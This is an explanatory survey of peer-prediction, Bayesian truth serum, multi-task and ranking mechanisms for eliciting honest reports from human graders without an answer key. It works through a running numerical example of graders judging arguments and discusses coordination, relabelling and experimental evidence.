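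The requirement that different signals produce different beliefs can also fail. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, give the example of gender. If everyone knows what share of the population is female, a woman learns nothing about others' answers from her own gender, and the method gives her no reason to report it honestly. They suggest combining the question with one whose answers are less predictable, such as which drink people prefer, and asking respondents to predict the joint distribution of answers.

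### What goes wrong on a small panel

The original method assumes a large panel, but companies rarely pay hundreds of people to read the same essay. Witkowski and Parkes show that the method can fail with three people, and that the number of people required depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

Prelec's formula for finite groups compares a grader with each colleague in turn, using the reports of everyone else. It also adds one to the count of each answer so that no share is zero. With three graders, "everyone else" is a single person. If that person says "sound", the formula gives "flawed" a share of one third, far above the 15% she predicted. A rare answer therefore looks surprisingly common even when nobody gives it. A grader who saw no flaw expects +0.76 per comparison for writing "flawed" and −0.29 for writing "sound", so she does better by reporting a flaw she didn't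 see. On this panel, honesty becomes her best reply only when there are 13 graders, and then by less than 0.01.

In Witkowski and Parkes's example, a person with the common signal expects a total score of −0.45 for honesty and +0.30 for lying. With the same prior and a very large group, honesty would have the higher expected score.

The logarithms are another weakness. A participant who predicts 0% for an answer that somebody gives receives a prediction score of minus infinity. Her prediction also makes the geometric mean for that answer zero, so everyone else who gives the answer receives an infinite score for it.

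### The robust version

Witkowski and Parkes fix these problems for questions with two possible answers. Their robust Bayesian truth serum works with any number of participants from three upwards, and the organiser still doesn't need to know the prior. Participants answer the same two questions as before, and the scoring uses three of them at a time:

1. The organiser takes a grader's verdict, a second grader's prediction and a third grader's verdict.
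2. It shifts the second grader's prediction up if the first grader said "flawed" and down if she said "sound". The size of the shift is the prediction's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. It treats the shifted number as the first grader's forecast of the third grader's verdict, and scores it with the quadratic rule.
4. It also scores the first grader's own prediction against the third grader's verdict with the same rule, and adds the two scores.

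The shifted number is called a "shadow" forecast. If the second grader predicts that 15% will say "flawed", the shift is 0.15, the distance from that prediction to 0. A "flawed" report from the first grader raises the forecast to 0.30, and a "sound" report lowers it to 0. If the second grader predicts 40%, the two possible shadow forecasts are 0.80 and 0.

As in peer prediction, the first grader does best when the forecast is as close as possible to her belief. Here, that belief is what she would think about the third grader if she also knew what the second had seen.

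| Second grader's prediction | Forecast after "flawed" | Forecast after "sound" | Belief if the first grader saw a flaw | Belief if she saw none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (saw no flaw) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 (saw a flaw) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

In both rows, a grader who saw a flaw is closer to the "flawed" forecast, and one who saw none is closer to the "sound" forecast. A grader doesn't know which row applies when she reports, but reporting honestly is her best choice in both.

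The general proof starts from the second grader's prediction, which reflects only her own signal. Adding the first grader's signal moves the belief up if the first grader saw a flaw and down if not, so the prediction lies strictly between the first grader's two possible beliefs. The two shadow forecasts are equally far from the prediction on either side, so a belief above the prediction is nearer to the upper forecast and a belief below it is nearer to the lower one.

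The size of the shift affects how strongly the rule rewards honesty. A grader who saw a flaw loses 0.15 on average by hiding it, and one who saw none loses 0.0375 on average by inventing one. In peer prediction, the average loss was 0.0625 for both. In an earlier technical report, Witkowski and Parkes moved the prediction only half as far. That would make the forecasts in the first row 0.225 and 0.075 and halve the reward for honesty.

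Each participant's total score lies between 0 and 2 whatever anyone reports, so nobody ever owes money or receives an infinite score. This protection is expensive because reading an argument raises a grader's average total by only 0.04. To cover $2 worth of effort, the organiser must pay $50 per point, and an honest grader would collect an average of $84 per argument. With four or more participants, the organiser can cap the total payment by leaving out one person at random, paying the others from a fixed budget and giving her whatever is left.

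The main limitation is the restriction to two answers. Radanovic and Faltings later developed robust versions for more than two answers. According to Prelec's slides, the first of these penalises differences between the predictions of people who gave the same answer.

### Choice matching

These rules are hard to explain to the people whose pay depends on them. *Eliciting health beliefs* notes that predicting other people's answers also adds mental effort. Several later methods keep the central idea but simplify the scoring or drop the predictions.

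Choice matching, the method of Cvitanić and colleagues, keeps the predictions but replaces the information score with the average prediction score of the other people who gave the same answer. Each person gets a weighted average of that number and her own prediction score. She gets zero if there is any answer that nobody else chose.

On the panel, a grader's verdict places her in a group of forecasters. Those who say "flawed" predict 40% and those who say "sound" predict 15%. A grader who saw a flaw thinks 40% is the best prediction, so she wants to be in the "flawed" group. These are the same two forecasts that the organiser had to know in advance for peer prediction, but now the graders supply them. The gap that rewards honesty is also the same, 0.25, but it affects only the part of her pay that depends on her group.

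This explanation also shows why people with the same signal needn't make identical predictions. With the logarithmic rule, the best predictions of any two people with the same signal only need to be closer together than those of two people with different signals. The distance between predictions is their relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Most participants can skip the prediction, as long as every answer has at least one other supporter who made a prediction. There must be at least two more participants than possible answers, so a panel that chooses between "flawed" and "sound" needs at least four graders.

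The second task can be something other than a prediction, as long as people with different honest answers would perform it differently. In a consumer survey, for example, it could be a choice between products. It isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for graders of arguments.

### Markets and bets

In *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017), people reveal their answers to a yes-or-no question by trading an asset worth the share of people who answer yes. If the panel traded an asset worth the share of "flawed" verdicts, a grader who saw a flaw would value it at 0.40 and one who didn't would value it at 0.15. At any price in between, the first would want to buy and the second would want to sell. Nobody has to state a prediction, and the organiser doesn't need to know the prior. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) builds on these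 markets to combine people's information about events whose outcome will never be known.

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) simplifies the idea further. The organiser announces the share of "yes" answers that everyone expects beforehand. A person who answers yes is betting that the actual share will be higher, and her pay is the actual share minus the announced one, multiplied by a stake. A person who answers no gets the same amount with the opposite sign. If everyone gives the same answer, the organiser cancels all bets.

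With the panel's base rate, the announced share of "flawed" verdicts is 20%. A grader who saw a flaw expects the actual share to be 40%, so she expects to win 0.20 of the stake by saying "flawed" and to lose 0.20 by saying "sound". A grader who saw no flaw expects a share of 15%, so she expects to win 0.05 by saying "sound". On average, a grader who reads the argument and answers honestly therefore earns 0.08 of the stake, and one who answers without reading earns nothing.

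To cover two dollars of effort, the stake must be at least $25. On a flawed argument, each grader who says "flawed" wins $10 and each one who says "sound" loses $10. On a sound argument, graders who say "sound" win $2.50 each and those who say "flawed" lose $2.50. An honest grader averages $2, exactly the cost of her effort, so the company doesn't overpay. She can still lose money on an individual argument. Baillon and colleagues prove the result for an infinitely large group whose members don't mind risk.

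The drawback of this simplicity is that the organiser must again know something about the prior, though only one number rather than the two forecasts peer prediction needed. Participants may disagree about everything else. The number can be somewhat wrong without discouraging honesty, since the honest answer is the better bet for any announced share between 15% and 40%. The incentive to read is again more sensitive to error. If the company announces 30% when the graders expect 20%, they can profit without any work by always betting on "sound", and the extra gain from reading falls by half, to $1 at the same stake.

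Taking the number from past verdicts also brings back the circularity that Witkowski and Parkes saw in peer prediction. If half of the earlier graders wrote "sound" on everything, the company would announce 10% instead of 20%. A careful grader who finds no flaw still expects 15%, which is above the announced number, so she does best by reporting a flaw anyway.

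## What is gained by comparing graders across many items?

The number announced in a peer bet stands for how often graders say "flawed" in general. If graders judge a batch of similar arguments, the organiser can measure that rate from their verdicts on the other arguments, without a prior or any predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed the first payment rule of this kind in 2013. A *multi-task mechanism* is a rule that compares two people's reports across several similar items.

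### Agreement beyond chance

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes how the rule works. The organiser secretly picks one argument that both graders have judged, and a grader earns a point if their verdicts on it match. The organiser then compares the grader's verdict on a second argument with her peer's verdict on a third, and the grader loses a point if those match. Because these two verdicts are on different arguments, the second comparison measures how often the graders would agree by chance.

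Two honest graders on the panel agree about the same argument 76% of the time. Their verdicts on different arguments match with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Honest grading therefore earns 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 points per argument. A grader who writes "sound" on everything matches an honest peer 80% of the time, whether their verdicts are on the same argument or different ones, so she averages 0. If everyone writes "sound", they all still earn 0, whereas that strategy earned the full dollar when the company paid a dollar for agreement.

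With a large batch, the organiser can average the penalty over all the other arguments. The penalty for saying "flawed" is then 0.2 points, the peer's overall rate of "flawed" verdicts, and the penalty for saying "sound" is 0.8. A grader's expected pay after each signal is the same as in the peer bet, so the stake that covers two dollars of effort is again $25.

| Pay at $25 per point | Peer says "flawed" | Peer says "sound" |
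|---|---|---|
| Grader says "flawed" | +$20 | −$5 |
| Grader says "sound" | −$20 | +$5 |

Measuring the rate on the current batch also avoids the circularity that made inventing flaws profitable when the organiser relied on past verdicts. Suppose half of a grader's peers write "sound" on everything. If she saw a flaw, she now expects a random peer to say "flawed" only 20% of the time, but the penalty has fallen to 10%, so she still gains 0.10 by reporting it. If she saw no flaw, she gains 0.025 by saying "sound". Honest reporting is still her best choice in both cases, although the reward for reading halves to $1.

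With two possible answers, this rule is *strongly truthful*, meaning graders earn more by being honest than by any other strategy, except that they earn the same if they all swap the labels "flawed" and "sound". The guarantee assumes that the graders' honest answers are positively correlated, which is plausible when they judge the same argument.

### When the items are not alike

The penalty measures chance agreement correctly only if all the arguments look alike before anyone reads them. Suppose half of them are on a topic where two in five arguments are flawed, and the other half are on a topic where none are. A fifth of the batch is still flawed, and honest graders still earn 0.08. But honest peers say "flawed" about 30% of the arguments on the first topic and 10% of those on the second. A grader who looks only at the titles can mark everything on the first topic "flawed" and everything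 on the second "sound". She matches her peer on 60% of the shared arguments and 50% of the mismatched pairs, so she earns 0.10, more than the 0.08 she would earn by reading.

The organiser can fix this by taking the penalty arguments from the same topic. But it can correct only for differences it has noticed, and graders may notice others.

When some flaws are harder to see than others, the rule can also pay the best grader on the panel less than the others. Suppose a third of the flaws are again the persuasive kind, which careful graders catch with probability 0.1 instead of 0.85. An ordinary careful grader then earns 0.130 per argument. A grader who catches every persuasive flaw and is equally good on everything else earns only 0.118, because nine out of ten peers contradict her on those arguments. She could raise her pay by not reporting the persuasive flaws that her peers miss.

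### More than two answers

Shnayder and colleagues extend Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to items with more than two possible answers, using a table called the *Delta matrix*. Each entry is the probability that two graders give a particular pair of answers to the same item, minus the probability that they give that pair to different items. On the panel, the entry is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 for two "flawed" verdicts, 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04 for two "sound" verdicts, and 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04 for each kind of disagreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays, on average, the sum of the two entries for agreement, 0.08.

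Now suppose graders can also call an argument "weak", and honest graders say "sound" 70% of the time, "weak" 20% and "flawed" 10%. The Delta matrix might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| | Peer says "sound" | Peer says "weak" | Peer says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader says "sound" | +0.080 | −0.055 | −0.025 |
| Grader says "weak" | −0.055 | +0.040 | +0.015 |
| Grader says "flawed" | −0.025 | +0.015 | +0.010 |

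If the rule counts only exact matches, an honest grader earns 0.080 + 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.130. A grader who softens every "flawed" to "weak" earns 0.135, because a peer who also had doubts is more likely to answer "weak". Exact matching is safe only if a grader's honest answer makes every other answer less likely from the peer. Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades on a large online course platform didn't meet this condition.

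Their own rule, *correlated agreement*, counts a pair of answers as a match whenever the pair's entry in the table is positive. "Weak" and "flawed" now match, and the expected pay for honest reporting is the sum of all the positive entries, 0.160. No strategy can earn more, because any strategy's expected pay is a sum of entries from the table, each counted at most once, and the sum for honest reporting includes every positive entry and no negative ones.

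The grader who softens "flawed" to "weak" also earns 0.160, so correlated agreement gives her no reason to distinguish the two. Shnayder and colleagues therefore claim a slightly weaker property, *informed truthfulness*, which means that no combination of strategies earns more than honesty and any strategy that ignores the signal earns strictly less. This rewards graders for reading, but a company that needs to separate weak arguments from flawed ones would be relying on graders to make that distinction without a reward.

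The organiser has to know which entries are positive, but not how large they are. If there are many items, it can estimate the signs from the reports themselves, but the guarantee is then only approximate.

### Payment as information

Subtracting chance agreement is one way to measure how strongly two people's reports depend on each other. Kong and Schoenebeck proposed paying people according to any suitable measure of this dependence. The standard measure is Shannon's *mutual information*, which is zero for independent reports and grows as each report becomes more useful for predicting the other. For two honest graders on the panel it is 0.028 in natural units, so knowing one grader's verdict removes only about 5.5% of the uncertainty about the other's.

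Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, give the two properties such a measure needs. It must be zero if the reports are independent, and it must satisfy the *data processing inequality*, which means that neither person can raise it by altering a signal before reporting it. Shannon's mutual information has both properties. A grader's report is connected to her peer's only through what she saw in the argument, so hiding, swapping or randomising her signals can weaken that connection but cannot strengthen it. If she hides half the flaws she sees, the mutual information falls from 0.028 to 0.012.

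This holds whatever the peer does with his own signals, so honesty is a dominant strategy, as it would be with an answer key. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, calls this property *dominant truthfulness*. It applies only to what graders report, not to whether they read the items. Kong notes that no such rule can reward effort when the other participants make none.

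An organiser who sees verdicts on a fixed number of items can't design a payment rule whose average exactly equals Shannon's mutual information. For a batch of *k* items, the average payment is always a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the probabilities of the different pairs of verdicts. Mutual information contains logarithms, so it isn't a polynomial.

### The determinant rule

Kong solved this by finding a measure that is a polynomial. For two possible answers, her rule works as follows:

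1. Both graders judge the same four or more arguments, and the organiser splits these into two groups of at least two.
2. For each group, the organiser counts how often each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs.
3. It multiplies the number of times both said "flawed" by the number of times both said "sound", then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The result is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts.
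4. It multiplies the two groups' determinants together and pays each grader in proportion to the result.

For questions with *C* possible answers, the rule needs at least 2*C* items. The expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the table of probabilities. On the panel, that determinant is 0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04, and its square is 0.0016.

If a grader distorts her signals, she multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. For example, hiding half the flaws halves the determinant to 0.02 and cuts her expected pay to a quarter. Because the rule squares the determinant, it works even for people who tend to disagree. It needs only two participants, who may hold different priors, and the organiser doesn't need to know how their answers are related.

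This generality makes payments noisy. With four arguments, the payment is always −1, 0 or +1, and honest graders on the panel average only 0.0064, so the company would need a stake of $1,250 to pay an average of $8 for the four. An honest grader would win that amount on 1.3% of batches, owe it on 0.6% and get nothing on the rest. Larger batches reduce the noise. Over 100 arguments with average pay of $200, the standard deviation is about $220, compared with about $100 for Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with an averaged penalty.

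Kong's proof also assumes that each grader applies one strategy to every item separately. A grader who sees the whole batch might not, for instance if she is reluctant to fail everything. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, shows that honesty is still a best response among all strategies for the whole batch, as long as the other graders treat each item separately. If they don't, honesty may no longer be a best response. In his example, two people always receive the same signal, and honesty earns them an average of 1/4. If they agree to answer the four items in a fixed alternating pattern, they earn 1 every time. On the panel, "flawed, sound, flawed, sound" would also earn 1 every time, about 156 times as much as honesty.

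One of Frongillo's lemmas implies that a grader can skip half the reading in batches of four without lowering her expected pay. According to the lemma, if she has the same signal for both arguments in a group of two, her expected pay is zero whatever she reports. She can therefore read the first argument, report it honestly, and give the second the opposite verdict without reading it. That verdict is correct if the second argument would have given her the opposite signal, and if it would have given her the same signal, her expected pay would have been zero even with an honest report.

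### How few items are enough

Aznag and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can work with three items or fewer, apart from one that always averages zero. With two possible answers and four or five items, the determinant measure is the only one available, and from six items there are others. They also improve the payment itself by averaging over every way of splitting the batch. For four items, this gives a simple schedule:

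| Pattern of the two graders' verdicts on four items | Payment |
|---|---|
| They agree on all four, two each way | 8/3 |
| They disagree on all four, two each way | 8/3 |
| Each of the four combinations occurs once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The averaging reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Honest graders on the panel would still get nothing on about 96% of batches.

Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that 2*n* items are necessary and sufficient when each participant has *n* possible answers. If one grader gives a verdict and the other gives one to five stars, no finite number of items is enough. Any rule that meets the conditions gives the grader with the longer scale an expected payment of zero, however well she works. If the organiser only needs to deter random answers and swapped labels, four items are enough,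 even with unequal scales.

The determinant can also be zero when the graders' answers are clearly related. In Kong's example with three possible answers, what the third implies about the peer's answer is exactly halfway between what the other two imply. An "unsure" option on the grading form could easily behave like this, and honest graders would then score zero on average.

These limits are consistent with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which needs only three items. They apply to mechanisms that must make honesty optimal for every possible relationship between the two people's signals, including a negative one, whereas Dasgupta and Ghosh assume a positive relationship. Kong contrasts her bounds with earlier impossibility results, including one by Zheng, Yu and Chen from 2021, which concern particular families of distributions. For a panel of graders who only have to say "flawed" or "sound",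 assuming a positive relationship is mild and greatly reduces noise, so the older rule looks like the better choice.

Another way around the limits is to let the number of items vary. Aznag and colleagues build a measure from the quadratic scoring rule that needs at most three items on average. It detects any dependence between the answers, including the kind the determinant misses. But one version pays a grader more the longer the questions continue, and the grader can prolong them by avoiding the answer that would end them.

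### Graders who dislike risk

All of these rules make honesty best on average, but that isn't enough for a grader who dislikes risk or who gets a bonus only above some cutoff. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with an averaged penalty, a grader who writes "sound" on everything earns exactly zero. An honest grader who reads 20 arguments at $25 per point averages $40, but with a standard deviation of about $45, so she could easily end up owing money.

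*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. A rule is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, for every possible score, a grader whose peer is honest is at least as likely to score that high or higher by being honest as by using any other strategy. Anyone who prefers higher scores then does best by being honest, whatever her attitude to risk or the cutoff for a bonus.

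They found no existing rule that meets this standard without strong assumptions. The Peer Truth Serum, for example, divides the reward for a match by how common the answer is. On the panel, it would award 5 points for matching on "flawed" and 1.25 for matching on "sound". An honest grader averages 1.25 points per argument, and one who always writes "flawed" averages 1. But the honest grader earns 5 points on only 8% of arguments, while the other does so on 20%, so a grader who cares only about 5-point rewards should always write "flawed".

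The simplest remedy is the lottery that Miller and colleagues suggested, in which a higher score only raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, scores run from −1 to 1, so an honest grader would have a 54% chance of winning and an idle one a 50% chance. Nobody owes money, but the result depends mostly on luck. The prize would have to be $50 to cover $2 of effort for a grader who doesn't mind risk, and honest graders would win an average of $27 per argument. Zhang and colleagues reduce the role of luck by dividing the items into groups, holding a separate lottery for each and averaging the results.

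A better rule for questions with two answers is called *enforced agreement*. The organiser decides in advance how many times each answer should appear in a grader's batch. If she gives one answer too often, the organiser flips enough of those verdicts at random to meet the required counts. It then pays her for matching her peer. Suppose the company requires 20 "flawed" verdicts per 100 arguments. If a grader writes "sound" on all of them, the company flips 20 at random, and she matches an honest peer 68% of the time. An honest grader who finds 20 flaws needs no flips and matches 76% of the time. The difference is 0.08, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but enforced agreement has no penalties.

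The guarantee holds if a grader who saw a flaw is more likely than one who didn't to have a peer who says "flawed", as on the panel. Simple agreement has a stricter requirement, that the peer's most likely verdict always matches the grader's own, and the panel doesn't meet it. The organiser doesn't need to know the right proportion of each answer. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, requiring graders to give each answer half the time produced scores that tracked effort better than those from most of the other rules that met the same standard. With more than two possible answers, enforced agreement rewards honesty only on average.

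Enforced agreement suits a panel of graders who dislike risk better than the determinant rule, as long as the form offers only two answers.

### Ranking arguments instead of marking them

A form that allows only two answers loses much of what a careful reader learns. Frongillo notes that such coarse reports can also undermine the determinant rule, as well as peer prediction. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking graders for rankings. A grader earns a point for every pair of items that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses one for every pair they order differently. The score is a version of *Kendall's tau*, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are. If two graders rank five arguments and agree on seven of the ten pairs, each scores 7 − 3 = 4.

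This is payment for agreement, which failed badly on the panel, but rankings have no safe majority answer because a grader has no reason, before reading, to think that one argument will come out above another. Suppose she then sees a flaw in argument A and none in argument B. An honest peer sees a flaw only in A with probability 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 and only in B with probability 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. He will probably miss the flaw in A, but if he sees a difference between the two arguments, there is a 79% chance he agrees with her about which is worse.

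Chen and colleagues prove that honest ranking is stochastically dominant under three main conditions. The items must be interchangeable beforehand, graders must treat them alike apart from their quality, and each grader's impressions must be more likely to order any two items correctly than incorrectly. Graders may differ in accuracy. The proof corrects a dishonest ranking one neighbouring pair at a time and shows that each swap improves the grader's chances of reaching any given score.

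The result covers shorter reports too. The organiser could ask each grader to name the 10 most doubtful arguments in a batch of 50, which roughly matches the panel's base rate. Her score against one peer would then be 50 times the number of arguments they both named, minus 100. Two graders who choose at random would have two arguments in common on average, giving an average score of zero. Graders can also rank different subsets, as long as the organiser scores each grader against a single randomly chosen peer and somebody else might rank every pair that she ranks.

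Persuasive flaws violate the third condition. A grader may be certain that A is flawed but think only one reader in ten will notice. She then expects a peer who sees a difference between A and B to call B the worse argument 61% of the time, so she does better by ranking A above B.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated rankings and on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. In the simulations, honest rankings were more likely to reach any given score, as the theory predicts. This did not hold at every score in the sushi data, but the real rankings still tended to score higher than random ones, and the average score fell steadily as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking more. Nobody was paid by the rule in these tests, so they don't show how people would respond to it.

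The theorem also assumes that the peers are honest. If all the graders submit the same ranking, they agree on every pair and earn the highest possible score. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the items to each grader in a different order and under different labels, so that graders who agree to "rank them as listed" submit different rankings. Graders could still coordinate on features of the arguments that shuffling can't hide, such as their length.

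## Can participants do better by coordinating than by being honest?

Under most of these rules, participants can do better by coordinating than by being honest. A grader does best by being honest if her colleagues are honest, but they could all settle on an easier strategy. Under the quadratic peer-prediction rule, graders who write "sound" on every argument score 0.9775 each, while honest graders average 0.85. If payments are set so that honest graders just cover their $2 of effort, those who always write "sound" get $22.40 for no effort.

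No grader gains by leaving this arrangement on her own. If her peer is certain to say "sound", she earns only 0.84 by reporting a flaw. Writing "flawed" on everything is also an equilibrium, though it pays just 0.64. With the unequal prizes of $40 and $10, it becomes the more profitable one. Graders who always agree on "flawed" get $40 per argument, four times the average for honest work. The company would then conclude that its AI system had never written a sound argument.

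### When everyone gives the same answer

Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that honesty never pays best when there are two possible answers and the organiser compares two people's reports on a single item. When a grader on the panel sees a flaw, she thinks her peer is more likely to answer "flawed", and that change has to tip her towards reporting the flaw. So "flawed" must pay more than "sound" when her peer is certain to say "flawed", and less when her peer is certain to say "sound". An honest grader sometimes disagrees with her peer, so she earns less than a grader who could always match her peer's answer. Even that grader would collect the payment for agreeing on "flawed" only some of the time and the payment for agreeing on "sound" the rest of the time, while a panel that always gives the same answer can collect the larger of the two every time.

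The truth serums have the same problem. Prelec's scores sum to zero across the panel, so graders who all write "sound" and predict that everyone will do so get zero each. Honest graders also average zero, but they have to read the arguments. Witkowski and Parkes's robust version gives the idle graders the maximum score of 2, compared with about 1.68 for honest ones.

As a remedy, Jurca and Faltings suggested in 2009 paying participants most for agreeing with nearly all of their peers rather than all of them. This needs at least four participants. Kong and colleagues prove a stronger result for questions with two answers. If the organiser knows the prior and the answers aren't equally common, the organiser can make the honest equilibrium pay more than every other equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly changing the method.

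For example, suppose eleven graders judge each argument, and the organiser deducts 0.3 from a grader's score whenever her ten colleagues all give the same verdict. She can't affect the deduction, so it doesn't change her incentives. Ten honest colleagues are unanimous on about 28% of arguments, so honest graders still average 0.77. If all the graders always write "sound", they lose 0.3 every time and average only 0.68.

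A well-organised group could get around this penalty. On each argument, ten members say "sound" and one says "flawed", so only the odd one out is penalised. If they take turns being the odd one out, they average 0.87 each. This isn't an equilibrium, because the member whose turn it is would earn more by saying "sound" like the others, so it works only if the graders trust each other.

Comparing reports across many items is a more reliable defence, since a panel that writes "sound" on everything then earns nothing, but the protection depends on how the comparison is made. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) describe a weakness in their own Peer Truth Serum, which divides the reward for a match by how common the answer has been. If the company publishes a 20% rate of "flawed" verdicts, graders who all write "flawed" on every item earn four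 times as much as honest ones. They propose measuring the rate on the current batch and keeping it private. If everyone then writes "flawed", the measured rate is 100% and they earn less than honest graders would.

### The Halloween experiment

Miller and colleagues expected participants to settle on honesty anyway, because strangers can't easily coordinate and many people would rather tell the truth. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

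Players heard a story about children visiting a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20% of the candies are M&M's, and in the other, 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child according to what that child and the others claim. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of everyone's earlier claims. Each player's bonus was his or her average pay per round, from $0.10 to $1.50.

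The researchers tried four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium:

| Payment rule | Expected pay for honesty | Pay for coordinating | Games that ended in coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, top prize for agreeing on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 | About 46%, on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Three players, equal prizes | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | Under 4% |
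| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% | None |
| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

When the prizes were equal, the payments did not favour gummy bears, but 55% of the candies were gummy bears. Players noticed this, and some said afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on the more common candy. On the grading panel, 80% of honest verdicts are "sound", so graders would have a much more obvious answer to coordinate on.

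The four-player rules prevented coordination but didn't produce honesty. When unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half of the players made nearly random claims. When unanimity paid badly, 16% of players were honest throughout, and by the end 26% were claiming M&M's every time.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as little effort as scheming.

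That condition limits how far the experiment applies to a company with essays to grade. Players learned which candy they had without any work, so the flat fee didn't have to motivate effort. A grader on a flat fee can skip the reading. The instructions also stressed that any claim was acceptable. Kong and colleagues note that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, which a real organiser would have good reason to do. Faltings and colleagues add that repeated rounds with the same partners are very different from normal crowd work. The experiment is good evidence that people can find an uninformative equilibrium when they can watch each other's reports, but much weaker evidence about flat fees for hard work.

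Faltings and colleagues saw no coordination when they asked workers to count the cameras, phones and similar devices visible in a photograph of a crowd. They even told some workers that such images contained 60 devices on average, which gave those workers an obvious number to agree on. Shnayder and colleagues suggest that the large number of possible answers made coordination harder. The workers also had no repeated rounds to learn from each other. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum*, likewise report that an experiment supported their rule, which is meant to make high effort part of the best-paid equilibrium.

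A grading form with two answers looks more like the Halloween game than the counting task. But the company can at least avoid showing graders each other's verdicts.

### What people learn over time

Graders may end up in an uninformative equilibrium without planning it together, just by doing more of what has paid well. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016) simulated this in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, with a large population that gradually shifts towards better-paid strategies. They took some settings from real peer assessments in online courses.

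In simulations, populations tended to drift towards a single answer when players were paid for agreement or under the original peer-prediction rule. In one example, this happened even though at least half of the players started out honest. The 2009 rule of Jurca and Faltings didn't prevent the drift. Unanimity isn't an equilibrium under that rule, but the populations settled very close to it. Multi-task rules did much better, and honesty was most stable under the correlated agreement rule.

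The panel has a similar tipping point. Under the quadratic peer-prediction rule, a grader who saw a flaw should report it only if she thinks her peer will say "flawed" with probability above 0.275. If the dishonest graders all write "sound", the probability is that high only when at least 69% of her colleagues are honest. Below that level, honest graders lose money by reporting flaws, and each one who stops being honest makes honesty less attractive to the rest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, reporting the flaw is worthwhile if any of her colleagues are honest. However, at $25 per point, the pay covers the effort of reading the argument only if all her colleagues read it too. At $50 per point, only half of them need to read it.

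In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) simulated peer grading with artificial and real data. They found that a rule's theoretical resistance to strategic reporting was a somewhat noisy predictor of how it performed.

Organised cheating has also happened at least once outside the laboratory. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (Dreber, 2019) asked scholars to forecast whether 3,000 findings in social and behavioural science would hold up if someone repeated the experiments. An independent team would choose only about 200 for testing. The project scored its survey rounds by peer prediction, and one of the organisers later said that defeating the algorithm should in theory take a lot of coordination. In the eighth round, the organisers found that about a third of the surveys came from a coordinated attack. According to the same organiser, the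 attack would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though not as many as the team had feared.

### Swapping the answers

Graders could also read every argument carefully and then report the opposite of what they found. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, this earns them the same reward as reporting honestly.

This tie between relabelling and honesty is hard to avoid when the organiser doesn't know the prior. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) show that for any rule such an organiser could use, and any way of relabelling the answers, there is some setting in which the relabelling pays at least as much as honesty.

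To see why, consider a mirror image of the panel, on which honest graders say "flawed" 80% of the time. If graders on the original panel swap their answers, their reports look the same as honest reports from the mirror panel. An organiser who doesn't know which panel it has hired must therefore pay the two groups the same. So if honesty paid more than swapping on the original panel, swapping would pay more than honesty on the mirror panel. The best an organiser can do across both panels is to make honesty and swapping pay equally.

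An organiser who knows the prior can do better. Suppose the company uses the original peer-prediction rule, and all of a grader's colleagues swap their answers. If she saw a flaw, she expects her peer to say "flawed" with probability 0.60, and if she saw none, with probability 0.85. Both are closer to the forecast of 0.40 than to that of 0.15, so she does best by writing "flawed" whatever she saw, which means that swapping is not an equilibrium.

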